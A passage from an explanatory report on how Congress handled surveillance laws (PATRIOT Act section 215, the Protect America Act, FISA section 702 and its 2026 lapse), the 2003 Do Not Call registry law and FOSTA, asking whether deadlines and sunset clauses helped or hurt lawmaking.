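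Russ Feingold of Wisconsin, the only senator who voted against the Act, had offered three amendments on 11 October. One would have kept tighter limits on investigators' access to business records. The majority leader, Tom Daschle, asked colleagues to reject all three, whatever their merits, to protect the agreement, and the Senate did so by wide margins. The business records provision, section 215, later became the most disputed part of the Act. As in 1912, 1986 and 1996, Congress had an alternative available and rejected it.

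### Section 215 and everyone's telephone records

A 1998 law had let the FBI ask the secret court for records only from transport companies, hotels, storage firms and vehicle rental firms. The FBI also had to give specific facts showing that the customer was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 removed both limits, so the FBI could demand "any tangible things" from anybody, as long as it wanted them for an authorised investigation of terrorism or foreign spying.

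Critics in the early years worried most about library records, but the government's largest use of the section was to collect telephone records in bulk. This use began after Congress tried to tighten the wording in March 2006 by requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant" to an investigation. On 24 May 2006 the secret court accepted the government's argument that practically all American telephone records met this standard, because analysts could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching the complete set.

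The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had been collecting the telephone records since late 2001 on the President's authority alone. Under the court's orders, which it renewed about every 90 days, telephone companies handed over the numbers, time and length of calls every day, but not their content. An analyst with reasonable suspicion about one number could look up every number in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers, then the contacts of those contacts. If each phone had 100 contacts, the three steps would reach about a million phones.

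The public learned of the bulk collection of phone records in June 2013, when The Guardian published an order to Verizon that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, who had managed the PATRIOT Act in the House, said that Congress had never intended such collection. In January 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

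The ACLU sued, and on 7 May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The judges reasoned that the word "relevant" would limit nothing if every record in the country was relevant to every investigation. The government argued that Congress had approved its reading by renewing the section in 2010 and 2011, but the court held that Congress could not have endorsed an interpretation that the public and many members did not know about. The court did not decide the constitutional question, and it declined to order a halt because the section was due to expire in three weeks.

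### The sunsets of 2005 to 2020

Congress missed its first deadline. In December 2005 the House approved a renewal, but on 16 December, hours after The New York Times revealed that the NSA had been wiretapping without warrants, 47 senators voted against ending debate. Congress then passed two extensions of about five weeks each. The law that Bush signed on 9 March 2006 made fourteen of the sixteen expiring provisions permanent. It extended section 215 and roving wiretaps for four more years, and it let a company that received a section 215 order consult a lawyer and challenge the order in the secret court.

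By November 2019 Congress had extended section 215 nine times, five of them for about three months or less. Three of the extensions passed through other bills: one on military spending, one to keep the government funded, and one originally introduced to change Medicare payments to doctors. In May 2011 President Barack Obama was in France when the deadline came, so a machine in Washington signed the renewal for him minutes before midnight. The government had prepared a classified summary of the telephone programme for members to read before that vote, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House, so most members reviewed the provision without knowing about the programme.

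The 1 June 2015 deadline worked better. The House had passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection, on 13 May by 338 to 88. The Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to renew section 215 unchanged. On 23 May the Senate fell three votes short of the 60 needed to take up the House bill, also rejected a two-month extension, and left for a recess. McConnell called senators back for a rare Sunday sitting on 31 May, a few hours before the deadline, and 77 of them voted to take up the House bill. Senator Rand Paul used the rules to delay final passage, so the provisions lapsed for two days before Obama signed the Act on 2 June.

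A shortened recess helped on that occasion because the bill was already finished. Members had introduced the first version of the FREEDOM Act in October 2013, and both chambers had spent more than a year amending and voting on it. Under the Act, the companies kept the records, and the government had to request them with a specific search term, such as a phone number. It also required officials to publish the secret court's significant rulings or a summary of them, and it let outside lawyers argue before that court.

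The replacement programme did not last either. In 2018 the NSA deleted hundreds of millions of records after discovering that companies had sent data it had no right to receive, and it soon ended the collection. The programme had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation. The remaining provisions were due to expire on 15 March 2020. The House passed a renewal on 11 March by 278 to 136, and the Senate passed an amended version in May by 80 to 16. President Trump threatened a veto, House leaders cancelled their vote, and the two chambers never agreed on a text. The provisions expired but still applied to investigations that had begun earlier.

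| PATRIOT Act provision | Sunset set in 2001 | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of which the owner learns only later (section 213) | None | In force |
| Orders for the addressing data of internet traffic (section 216) | None | In force |
| "A significant purpose" test for intelligence wiretaps (section 218) | End of 2005 | Permanent since 2006 |
| Roving wiretaps in intelligence cases (section 206) | End of 2005 | Expired in March 2020 |
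| Business records (section 215) | End of 2005 | Expired in March 2020, and the narrower 1998 rule applies again |

Most of the Act has therefore lasted, including provisions that attracted little attention in 2001, such as Section 213. Ashcroft presented that section as a tool against terrorism, but investigators have used it mainly in drug cases. It has no sunset clause, so Congress has never had to vote on whether to keep it.

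### The secret rulings behind the 2007 law

The warrantless wiretapping that the Times exposed in December 2005 covered communications with one party abroad and one party whom officials linked to terrorism. The administration had avoided FISA because it found the procedures too burdensome. It then asked the secret FISA court for approval, and in January 2007 a judge approved the surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service, that order let the government decide whether it had probable cause against a given person. At the May renewal, the court required its own judges to make that decision for each target. The administration complained that the individual applications took "considerable resources" and had opened an "intelligence gap".

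Changes in technology had contributed to the problem. In 1978 a wiretap inside the United States usually meant listening to somebody there. By 2007 two people in Pakistan might email each other through an American company, and collecting their messages could require a court order even though neither had any rights under American privacy law. Almost everyone in Congress agreed that FISA should not protect such foreigners. Members disagreed about how to treat a foreign target's conversations with Americans and who would check that the targets were really abroad.

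The Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, sent Congress a long proposal in April 2007. Members therefore had nearly four months to consider some of the ideas, but the ruling that made them urgent was classified. Voters heard of it only when the House Republican leader, John Boehner, mentioned it on television at the end of July.

### Four days in August

The Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, introduced the Protect America Act on Wednesday 1 August 2007, just before the summer recess. On Friday Bush said he would ask Congress to stay in session until it passed a bill he could sign. The Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 110-55, the Protect America Act of 2007* describes day by day how quickly the choices narrowed.

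The Senate voted on two bills that Friday, both needing 60 votes. Senators first agreed by unanimous consent that the main provisions of McConnell's bill would expire after 180 days, and it then passed 60 to 28. A Democratic alternative got 43 votes. That evening House leaders brought up another Democratic bill, which gave the court a larger role, under suspension of the rules. That procedure requires a two-thirds majority, and the bill failed 218 to 207. On Saturday the House took up the Senate bill under a procedure that required only a simple majority and passed it at 10.19 p.m., 227 to 183, with 41 Democrats in favour. Bush signed it on Sunday 5 August.

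Congress passed Bush's bill even though Democrats controlled both chambers. They could have brought their own bill back to the House under a special rule and passed it by majority, but the Senate had already rejected something similar, and Bush had made clear that he would not sign it. That left them to pass his bill or go into recess without a law, and a terrorist attack during the recess could have ended political careers. The request to stay in session worked because it made leaving look dangerous. It added hardly any time for debate, and no committee held a markup of the bill that passed.

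The Act let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence approve surveillance for up to a year, without naming individual targets, if they certified that the targets were reasonably believed to be abroad. Officials could then direct American companies to help, and the Act shielded those companies from lawsuits. The court reviewed only the procedures for deciding who was abroad, and it had to accept them unless the government's judgment was "clearly erroneous". The Congressional Research Service noted that the Act did not specify where officials could collect information or from whom, so it might reach Americans in the United States who held information "concerning" somebody overseas. On the night the House passed the Act, Speaker Nancy Pelosi wrote to the committee chairmen asking them to prepare a replacement as soon as possible.

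### When the same demand failed

The Protect America Act's 180 days were due to run out on 1 February 2008. By then the Senate was working on a long-term bill that would protect telephone companies from lawsuits over the earlier warrantless programme, and the House would not accept that protection. Both chambers passed a fifteen-day extension on 29 January. On 13 February the House rejected a further 21-day extension. Republicans opposed it because they wanted the Senate's bill, and some Democrats because they disliked the Act altogether.

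Bush again demanded a vote before members left town, and offered to postpone a trip to Africa. House leaders sent members home for a week's recess anyway, and the Act expired on 16 February.

The President gave the same warning about surveillance as he had in August. The main difference was that members now knew the surveillance would continue if the law expired. Approvals already granted ran for up to a year, so the earliest would not end until August 2008. One company, Yahoo, had refused to comply with the instructions it received, and the secret court decided that it could still enforce them under the expired law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

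That left Congress with no statute in force for almost five months, and no crisis followed. Negotiators used the time to reach a compromise, the FISA Amendments Act, which the House passed in June by 293 to 129 and the Senate in July by 69 to 28. Bush signed it on 10 July 2008. The act gave the telephone companies their protection. In return, it gave the court a fuller review of the government's procedures, including whether they met the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, and required investigators to get an individual court order to target an American abroad.

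The hurried Protect America Act lasted 195 days. Its six-month limit did much of what the limit's backers hoped for, but the replacement arrived late and kept the law's central idea, approval for a whole programme instead of each target. That idea became section 702 in the 2008 Act.

### How section 702 works

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify how agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. The secret court approves the certification for up to a year or orders the government to correct it. The government can then direct American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. There are nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to Michigan Public's *Congress passes stopgap plan for controversial spy tool* (2026).

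The collection also includes Americans' messages. Suppose an engineer in Ohio exchanges emails with a supplier in Istanbul whom the NSA has targeted. Those emails enter the collection, and an FBI agent can later search it for the engineer's email address. The agent needs approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer, but not from a judge. Members of both parties have wanted a warrant requirement for such searches since the law's early years. Intelligence officials answer that the government has already collected the messages lawfully and that getting a warrant would slow down urgent cases.

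Courts have mostly supported the government. In 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge by lawyers and journalists because they could not prove that anyone had monitored them, and the programme's secrecy made such proof nearly impossible. Criminal defendants brought later cases, and JURIST's *Controversy and Change* (2024) reported that judges had consistently upheld the law. Searching the collected messages is more open to legal challenge than collecting them. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, a federal appeals court suggested in 2019 that a search for an American's messages might need a separate warrant, and a trial judge in New York reached that conclusion in the same case in December 2024. The secret court has rejected that conclusion.

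### Seven extensions

| When Congress acted | New expiry date | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | Renewed section 702 unchanged |
| December 2017 | 19 January 2018 | Short extension in a spending bill |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Required court-approved rules for searches |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | Short extension in the annual defence bill |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Renewed with 56 changes |
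| 17 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | Short extension |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Short extension |

The 2024 renewal changed the most. The secret court's rulings had shown hundreds of thousands of improper FBI searches, including some on protesters and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The new law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, barred searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crime, with limited exceptions. It required the FBI's deputy director to approve searches about politicians or journalists, set minimum penalties for agents who broke the rules, and permanently stopped the NSA from collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. An amendment to require warrants for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

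House conservatives had already blocked the bill once, and Speaker Mike Johnson won them over by cutting the renewal from five years to two. The House passed it 273 to 147. The Senate passed it shortly after the midnight deadline, and the renewal was the shortest Congress had ever given Section 702, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*.

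Marquis (2025), in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, called the reforms successful and thought Congress might renew the law unchanged because of them. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours a warrant requirement, was unsure what good they had done, telling CyberScoop in April 2026, "I don't think we know."

The same law also enlarged the programme. Since 2008 the government had been able to demand help only from companies such as telephone carriers and email services. The 2024 law added any service provider with "access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, apart from homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. Congress made the change because of a secret ruling that one company fell outside the old definition, but the new wording seemed to cover landlords and repair firms too. Goitein (2026) told Congress that it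 exposed "a dizzying range" of businesses to such demands. To get the bill through before the deadline, Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the definition later in the year. Congress never did so, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, reports that negotiators left the fix out of that December's defence bill.

### The lapse of 2026

Despite the deadline of 20 April 2026, members of Congress left in late March for a two-week recess with no agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026), while President Trump pressed for an 18-month extension and cited the war in Iran. When they returned, Republicans who wanted a warrant requirement helped defeat both that extension and a five-year renewal. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that the House then passed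 a stopgap overnight and the Senate approved it by voice vote the next morning.

On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal, 235 to 191. It set prison terms of up to five years for deliberate misuse and required a written reason, but not a warrant, for every search about an American. It also included an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which Senate leaders would not accept. The next day, hours before the deadline, Congress passed another stopgap, 261 to 111 in the House.

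That deadline produced one concession. The secret court had issued a classified opinion on the programme in March. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who has sought reform for years, agreed to support the extension only after the Intelligence Committee's leaders promised to ask the administration to release the opinion. They asked for publication within fifteen days. As of 22 June, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the opinion had been published.

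A deal seemed possible in May. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for using his post to attack the President's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats who had always supported section 702 said they would not renew it while Pulte was in line for the job. On 5 June they blocked a long-term bill in the Senate. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats voting no, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Both chambers left Washington the same day, and section 702 expired on 12 June.

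The surveillance continued because the secret court had approved a new certification in March, which the 2008 Act keeps valid until it expires on 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply or face fines of $250,000 a day. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told NPR that the lapse was not "a horrific risk", but that Congress had been irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk. The worry was that a company might stop supplying data while a court considered its objection. The court's 2008 decision against Yahoo makes such an objection unlikely to succeed, though Roll Call noted in July that nobody had yet tested the current arrangement in court.

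After March 2027 the government would have to return to filing individual applications that show probable cause for each target. It could hardly prepare hundreds of thousands of applications a year. Many targets would also not qualify, since section 702 covers foreigners who are useful sources of information as well as foreign agents.

### Did the expiry dates help?

One argument for sunset clauses is that Congress adopted nearly every significant limit on these surveillance powers as part of a renewal: the right to challenge a section 215 order in 2006, the end of bulk telephone collection in 2015, and the rules on FBI searches in 2018 and 2024. The 1986 rule on old email had no expiry date, and it is still in the statute even though the House voted unanimously to fix it.

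An expiry date does not ensure that legislators know how the government is using a law, however. Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011 without restricting the telephone programme, because most members did not know how the government was using the section. The 2015 reform needed Snowden's leak, the privacy board's report and the *Clapper* ruling as well as a deadline.

Critics of deadlines say that supporters of a surveillance power use them to avoid reform. The Brennan Center argued in June 2026 that warnings about a lapse were meant to frighten members into renewing section 702 without reform, since the surveillance was lawful until March 2027 whatever Congress did. A good deal of evidence supports this. Speaker Johnson had warned that about 65 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing depended on section 702, and the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must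 Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quoted Warner as saying that "we couldn't go without" it for six months. A month after the lapse, Roll Call found that neither chamber was in a hurry. By then, Trump had announced that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his voter identification bill.

Short extensions are the other drawback. The five that Congress gave section 215 between 2005 and 2019 would have been justified if members had used the extra weeks to examine the law, as they did in early 2006, when they won some changes. In April 2026 they used the time mostly to count votes. The broad definition of 2024 is the clearest example of a deadline leading to bad text, because members added it on the House floor a week before expiry and the promise to fix it afterwards had no date.

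Yet removing the deadlines would probably not have made Congress more careful. When the 2026 lapse took the pressure away, members dropped the subject instead of debating it more calmly. They returned to it after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which gave the programme's supporters a new reason to hurry. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who supports the programme, wants a renewal before the new Congress meets because "it's going to be a very different 702" that passes afterwards. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill.

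Opponents want to wait for the same reason. On 12 November, Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders to keep surveillance out of the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Guariglia (2026) made the same argument on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that reform had never felt so close. If the defence bill passes without section 702, the new Congress will have about ten weeks from 3 January before the court's approval runs out.

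## The Do Not Call law of 2003, passed in a day

In September 2003, Congress settled the legal status of the national Do Not Call registry in one day of voting. The registry is a list of telephone numbers that most telemarketers may not call, and people can add their numbers for free. Two days before the vote, a federal judge had ruled that the FTC had no authority to run it. The law that overrode the ruling is two sentences long because the FTC had already spent three years writing the rule that Congress approved.

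| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2002 | The FTC adopts a rule creating the registry |
| 11 March 2003 | President George W. Bush signs a law letting the FTC charge telemarketers for access to the list |
| 27 June 2003 | The FTC opens the registry to the public |
| 23 September 2003 | A judge in Oklahoma rules that the FTC lacked authority to create it |
| 24 September 2003 | House members introduce a bill approving the rule |
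| 25 September 2003 | Both chambers pass the bill, and a judge in Colorado blocks the registry on free-speech grounds |
| 29 September 2003 | Bush signs the bill |
| 17 February 2004 | An appeals court reverses both judges |

### The rule that came first

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 allowed the FCC to set up a national do-not-call list, but the FCC decided in 1992 that it would not be an "efficient, effective, or economic" way to stop unwanted calls. The FCC instead required each company to keep its own list of people who had asked it not to call again. In 1994 Congress told the FTC to ban abusive telemarketing, including patterns of calls that a reasonable consumer would consider an abuse of privacy. The 1994 law did not mention a registry, and the FTC also started with company lists.

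When each company kept its own do-not-call list, people had to repeat their request to every new caller, could not check whether a company had removed their number, and needed their own records to prove a violation.

The 1994 law required the FTC to review its rule within five years. The agency began the review in November 1999 by announcing a public forum on unwanted telemarketing calls, according to its *Do Not Call Amendments to the Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2003). It proposed a national registry in January 2002 and received more than 64,000 comments, most of them in favour. It could also study the do-not-call laws that at least 27 states had passed. After sellers objected to the proposal, the FTC let companies keep calling their existing customers.

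The FTC planned to fund the registry with fees from telemarketers. A Senate bill that would have funded it in 2002 never reached the floor because of what Senator Ernest Hollings called "well organized holds", according to the Congressional Record. Congress provided the money through a spending law in February 2003 and the fee law in March. People registered more than 10 million numbers in the registry's first three days and more than 50 million by late September. Telemarketers had to stop calling those numbers by 1 October.

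### Two sentences in two days

The Direct Marketing Association, a trade group, and several telemarketing firms sued in Oklahoma City. In *U.S. Security v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge West (2003) ruled for them on the registry. Congress had expressly given the FCC power to create a national list but had given the FTC no such power, and West refused to infer it. The FTC cited the two funding laws passed that year, but West held that a funding law can approve an agency's action only if that purpose is plain, and that these laws only acknowledged that the registry existed.

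Members of Congress called the ruling absurd, but some had seen the problem coming. Hollings told the Senate that the House had wanted to bar the FTC from spending the money without explicit authorisation, but negotiators had removed that language. Representative John Dingell recalled that the FTC had said in hearings that it needed no further authority. A sentence in the March law explicitly authorising the registry would have prevented the September emergency.

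Dingell and Billy Tauzin, the senior members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced a corrective bill on the evening of 24 September. The committee released it without a markup, and the House debated it for an hour the next morning. Tauzin read the bill aloud in full, joking that members were sometimes accused of voting for bills they had not read. That afternoon the Senate agreed by unanimous consent to vote after no more than ninety minutes of debate, with no amendments. The House passed the bill 412 to 8 and the Senate 95 to 0.

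*Public Law 108-82* (2003) authorises the FTC to "implement and enforce a national do-not-call registry" under the 1994 Act and ratifies the registry provision in the FTC's existing rule. Congress wrote no definitions, exemptions or penalties because the FTC already had them. Charities and political campaigns could still call, and so could companies that had done business with the person in the previous 18 months. Anyone else who called a registered number risked a fine of up to $11,000 per call.

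The speed had a small drawback, because the House considered the bill on terms that barred amendments. Representative Rush Holt thought the exemptions were too generous, and Representative Steve Buyer wanted to protect stricter state laws such as Indiana's, but they could only put their concerns in the record.

Six days passed between West's ruling and Bush's signature. But the law was one of the best prepared in the record, following a three-year review, tens of thousands of comments and years of experience in the states. Members only had to vote yes or no on a finished rule, which 50 million registrations had shown to be popular. The vote is therefore weak evidence that Congress can draft sound rules from scratch in a day. The same idea ran into holds in 2002, before the public had signed up. The law also didn't depend on extra time in session, since both chambers were already meeting.

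### The free-speech case

Shortly after Congress voted, a second judge blocked the registry. Nottingham (2003), in *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, ruled in Denver that the registry violated the First Amendment because it stopped calls from businesses but not from charities. The new law could not fix this problem, since Congress cannot authorise an agency to violate the Constitution. In the House debate that morning, members had dismissed the free-speech question in a few sentences.

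Part of the difficulty came from the PATRIOT Act, which had extended the FTC's telemarketing rules to professional fundraisers who call on behalf of charities. The agency then had to decide whether the registry should cover them, and left them out. According to the FTC's *The Status of the National Do Not Call Registry* (2003), the agency had evidence that businesses ignored requests not to call again but no evidence that fundraisers did.

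Nottingham relied on a 1993 Supreme Court decision against Cincinnati, which had banned racks of advertising leaflets but allowed newspaper racks. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado, Oklahoma and neighbouring states, suspended his order while it considered the case. The FTC began accepting complaints on 11 October (Stanford CIS, 2003).

In February 2004 the Tenth Circuit appeals court upheld the registry in *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The court applied the test for limits on advertising, which is easier to meet than the one that defeated the internet indecency bans. The government had to show a substantial interest, a rule that directly served it, and a reasonable fit between the two.

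- Privacy at home and protection from fraud were substantial interests, which nobody disputed.
- The registry served them on a large scale. By the telemarketers' own estimate, an average consumer received 2.64 sales calls a week. For 50 million registered numbers, that came to 6.85 billion calls a year. Cincinnati's ban, by contrast, had covered 62 of at least 1,500 news racks.
- The rule fitted its purpose because it applied only to people who had asked for it. The judges compared it to a "No Solicitation" sign in a front yard.

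The main legal difference between the registry and the internet bans of 1996 and 1998 was that each household could choose whether to opt out of telemarketing calls. The bans had lost in court partly because parents could use filters instead, and the registry already worked like a filter. In October 2004 the Supreme Court declined to hear the telemarketers' appeal.

The appeals court also disagreed with West. It found that the FTC's reading of the 1994 Act was at least permissible and that the September law had removed any doubt. The emergency law may therefore have been unnecessary, although without it the registry's legal basis would have stayed in doubt for months. The court had deferred to the agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so the 2003 law is more useful now than it was then because its explicit approval does not depend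 on deference.

### Repairs without a crisis

Congress has since adjusted the Do Not Call program without the last-minute extensions that surveillance law has needed. A 2004 spending law led the FTC to make telemarketers check the list monthly instead of quarterly.

The FTC's power to collect fees ran only through 2007. Each registration lasted five years, so numbers people added in June 2003 would have dropped off the list in June 2008. In February 2008 Bush signed one law that continued the fees and another that made registrations permanent. The second appears in the U.S. Code under the heading "Prohibition of expiration date". A number now leaves the list only when its owner asks or when the phone company disconnects and reassigns it.

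The registry still operates, and the FTC set new access fees from 1 October 2026, according to TCPAWorld's *FTC Announces 2027 Telemarketer Fees to Access the National Do Not Call* (2026). As with the agency's children's privacy rules, most of the details are in a regulation the FTC can revise.

### 258 million numbers and 2.6 million complaints

The list worked well at first, by the FTC's own account. The agency's *Annual Report to Congress for FY 2005* (2006) reported more than 107 million numbers on the list and described compliance as high and unwanted calls as falling.

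The registry held about 258.5 million numbers at the end of September 2025, or roughly three for every four people in the country, according to Orrick's *FTC releases its 2025 National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). The FTC reported receiving 2.6 million complaints that year, more than the year before but about 48 percent fewer than the roughly five million it received in 2021. Most were about robocalls, which play a recorded message, and robocall complaints remained well below their 2017 peak, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026).

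Complaints are an imperfect measure, because people who expect nothing to happen may stop reporting calls. By one industry estimate, Americans received about 58 billion robocalls in 2019 and more than 50 billion in 2024, a far smaller drop than the one in complaints. Those totals include lawful calls, such as pharmacy reminders.

The registry depends on sellers who obey the law. A company downloads the list and removes the registered numbers from its own. Businesses with an office and a bank account have good reason to do this, because they can be sued. In 2020 the satellite television company Dish Network agreed to pay $210 million to settle a government lawsuit over millions of unlawful sales calls. By the early 2020s the FTC had brought about 150 cases under its do-not-call and robocall rules. Consumers can also sue a seller who repeatedly calls a registered number.

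Internet calling weakened that system by making it cheap to call from anywhere and easy to hide. Suppose a fraud ring abroad sells fake debt relief over internet phone lines that it rents for a fraction of a cent per call. Its software dials thousands of numbers at once, plays a recorded sales pitch, and can display any caller number the ring chooses. A woman in Tucson whose number is on the registry sees a local number and reports it to the FTC, but it belongs to a dentist who never called her. To find the real caller, investigators must trace the call from carrier to carrier back to the first provider, which may be in another country or out of business. The ring never downloaded the registry, and its recorded pitch would have been illegal even if she had not registered.

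Even when officials identify illegal callers, they often cannot collect the fines. Between 2015 and early 2019, the FCC ordered $208 million in fines for illegal calls and collected $6,790. The appeals court had foreseen part of this problem in 2004. The telemarketers had suggested that people could protect themselves with caller ID and blocking devices, but the judges declined to force consumers into "a technological arms race with the telemarketing industry." The registry spared consumers from having to use such devices against lawful sellers, but not against criminals.

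The 2003 law therefore does well on most tests of durability. It is in force, the courts have upheld it, and it has needed no emergency renewals. Its wording covers sales calls made over the internet as fully as those made by a person at a desk in 2003. But enforcement depends on identifying and punishing the caller, so it works against companies that officials can find and poorly against the rest.

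Congress tried a different method in the TRACED Act, which put duties on phone companies, which officials can find. President Trump signed it on 30 December 2019, eleven months after senators introduced it. Carriers had to start attaching a digital signature to calls on the internet-based parts of their networks, showing whether the caller had a right to use the number displayed. The Act also supported an industry group that traces illegal calls back through the carriers, and gave officials more time to bring cases. The signature can expose a forged number, but it does not show that the caller is honest, because a fraud ring can rent a real number. It can also disappear when a call passes through older telephone equipment.

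## Laws on harmful content under public pressure: FOSTA and the Take It Down Act

Congress has put legal pressure on websites that carry illegal material from their users, as it did on phone companies in the TRACED Act. In 2018 it passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which removed part of websites' Section 230 protection from lawsuits. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites to remove an intimate image within 48 hours if the person shown reports that it was published without consent. Both laws followed publicity about young victims, and few members of Congress voted against either.

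### Backpage and the case for a new law

Federal law defines sex trafficking as making adults sell sex through force, fraud or coercion, or causing anyone under 18 to sell it by any means. By the mid-2010s Backpage was the leading American site for commercial sex ads, partly because of an earlier campaign against Craigslist. Craigslist removed its "adult" section in September 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers then moved to Backpage, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

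Three young women sued Backpage, saying that traffickers had advertised them there when they were minors. In March 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston ruled that Section 230 protected the site, even if its owners had designed it to make trafficking easier. The judges added that any remedy would have to come from Congress.

A Senate subcommittee was already investigating Backpage. When the company's chief executive ignored its subpoena, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce it in court. In January 2017 the subcommittee reported that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that a child was for sale, such as "lolita" and "amber alert", from advertisements before publishing them.

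That finding increased pressure for a new law, but it also suggested that existing law might be enough, because Section 230 does not protect a website's own words or block federal prosecutions. On 29 March 2018 a federal judge in Boston let one victim's claim proceed because she alleged that Backpage had rewritten her advertisement. On 6 April federal agents seized the site, and prosecutors charged its owners and managers under racketeering and money laundering laws. President Trump signed FOSTA five days later, after its main target had closed.

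### Two bills merged on the House floor

Representative Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, introduced FOSTA on 3 April 2017, and Senators Rob Portman and Richard Blumenthal introduced a companion bill, SESTA, that August. A House subcommittee heard testimony in November. The witnesses included the head of a victims' charity, a state police investigator and Eric Goldman, a law professor who defended Section 230, according to the U.S. House of Representatives.

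In December the House Judiciary Committee replaced Wagner's text. Advertisements rarely reveal that a person is underage or coerced, so prosecutors struggled to prove that a website's operators knew about a particular victim. The new text made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, which is easier to prove. Anti-trafficking groups and survivors objected that it dropped the changes to Section 230 that would have let victims sue, and they asked members to withdraw their sponsorship.

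House leaders settled the dispute by combining the two approaches. Representative Mimi Walters offered the core of the Senate bill as a floor amendment, and leaders announced the plan less than a week before the vote. The free-market research institute R Street and five other groups asked for more hearings before the vote (R Street, 2018). They warned of a "moderator's dilemma" like the one the Prodigy ruling had created. If a dating site's moderator sees a suspicious profile and wrongly leaves it up, a victim's lawyers can argue that the site knew about the trafficking, while a site that doesn't review profiles creates no such evidence.

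The bill came to the floor on 27 February 2018 under a special rule, as a briefing by conservative House members, the Republican Study Committee's *H.R. 1865* (2018), had announced. The rule allowed ten minutes of debate on the Walters amendment. The Justice Department sent its views on the same day. Its letter, printed in the Congressional Record's *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018), supported the bill but raised three problems:

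- The new crime was broader than necessary, because it could cover one person using a mobile phone to arrange paid sex between consenting adults. The House fixed this by limiting the crime to people who own, manage or operate an online service.
- The Senate text defined "participation in a venture", a phrase in the existing trafficking law, as "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" the crime. The department called this unnecessary and said it would give prosecutors more to prove.
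- The changes to Section 230 applied to conduct before the law existed. The department considered this unconstitutional, because the government may not punish people for acts that were legal at the time.

The House fixed neither of the last two problems. Bob Goodlatte, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, told members that his committee would have repaired the clause on past conduct under normal procedure, but he voted for the bill. The bill passed 388 to 25. Reason (2018), a libertarian magazine, overstated the Justice Department's objection to one clause by reporting that the department had declared the bill unconstitutional.

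The Senate could have corrected the text, but any change would have sent the bill back to the House. Senators passed it unchanged on 21 March, 97 to 2. Rand Paul and Ron Wyden, the co-author of Section 230, voted no.

### Websites acted before prosecutors did

FOSTA's new crime carries up to ten years in prison. The maximum rises to 25 if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards that the site contributes to trafficking. States can prosecute websites for the same conduct. Section 230 no longer blocks victims' lawsuits against a website that itself broke the federal trafficking law. Congress did not define "promote" or "facilitate".

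Two days after the Senate vote, Craigslist closed all its personal ads, including those unrelated to sex, and blamed FOSTA. It also closed its therapeutic services section, where Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, had found many of his clients. Other sites closed sections too. These companies had little to gain from testing what the law meant by "facilitate" when a mistake could send an executive to prison.

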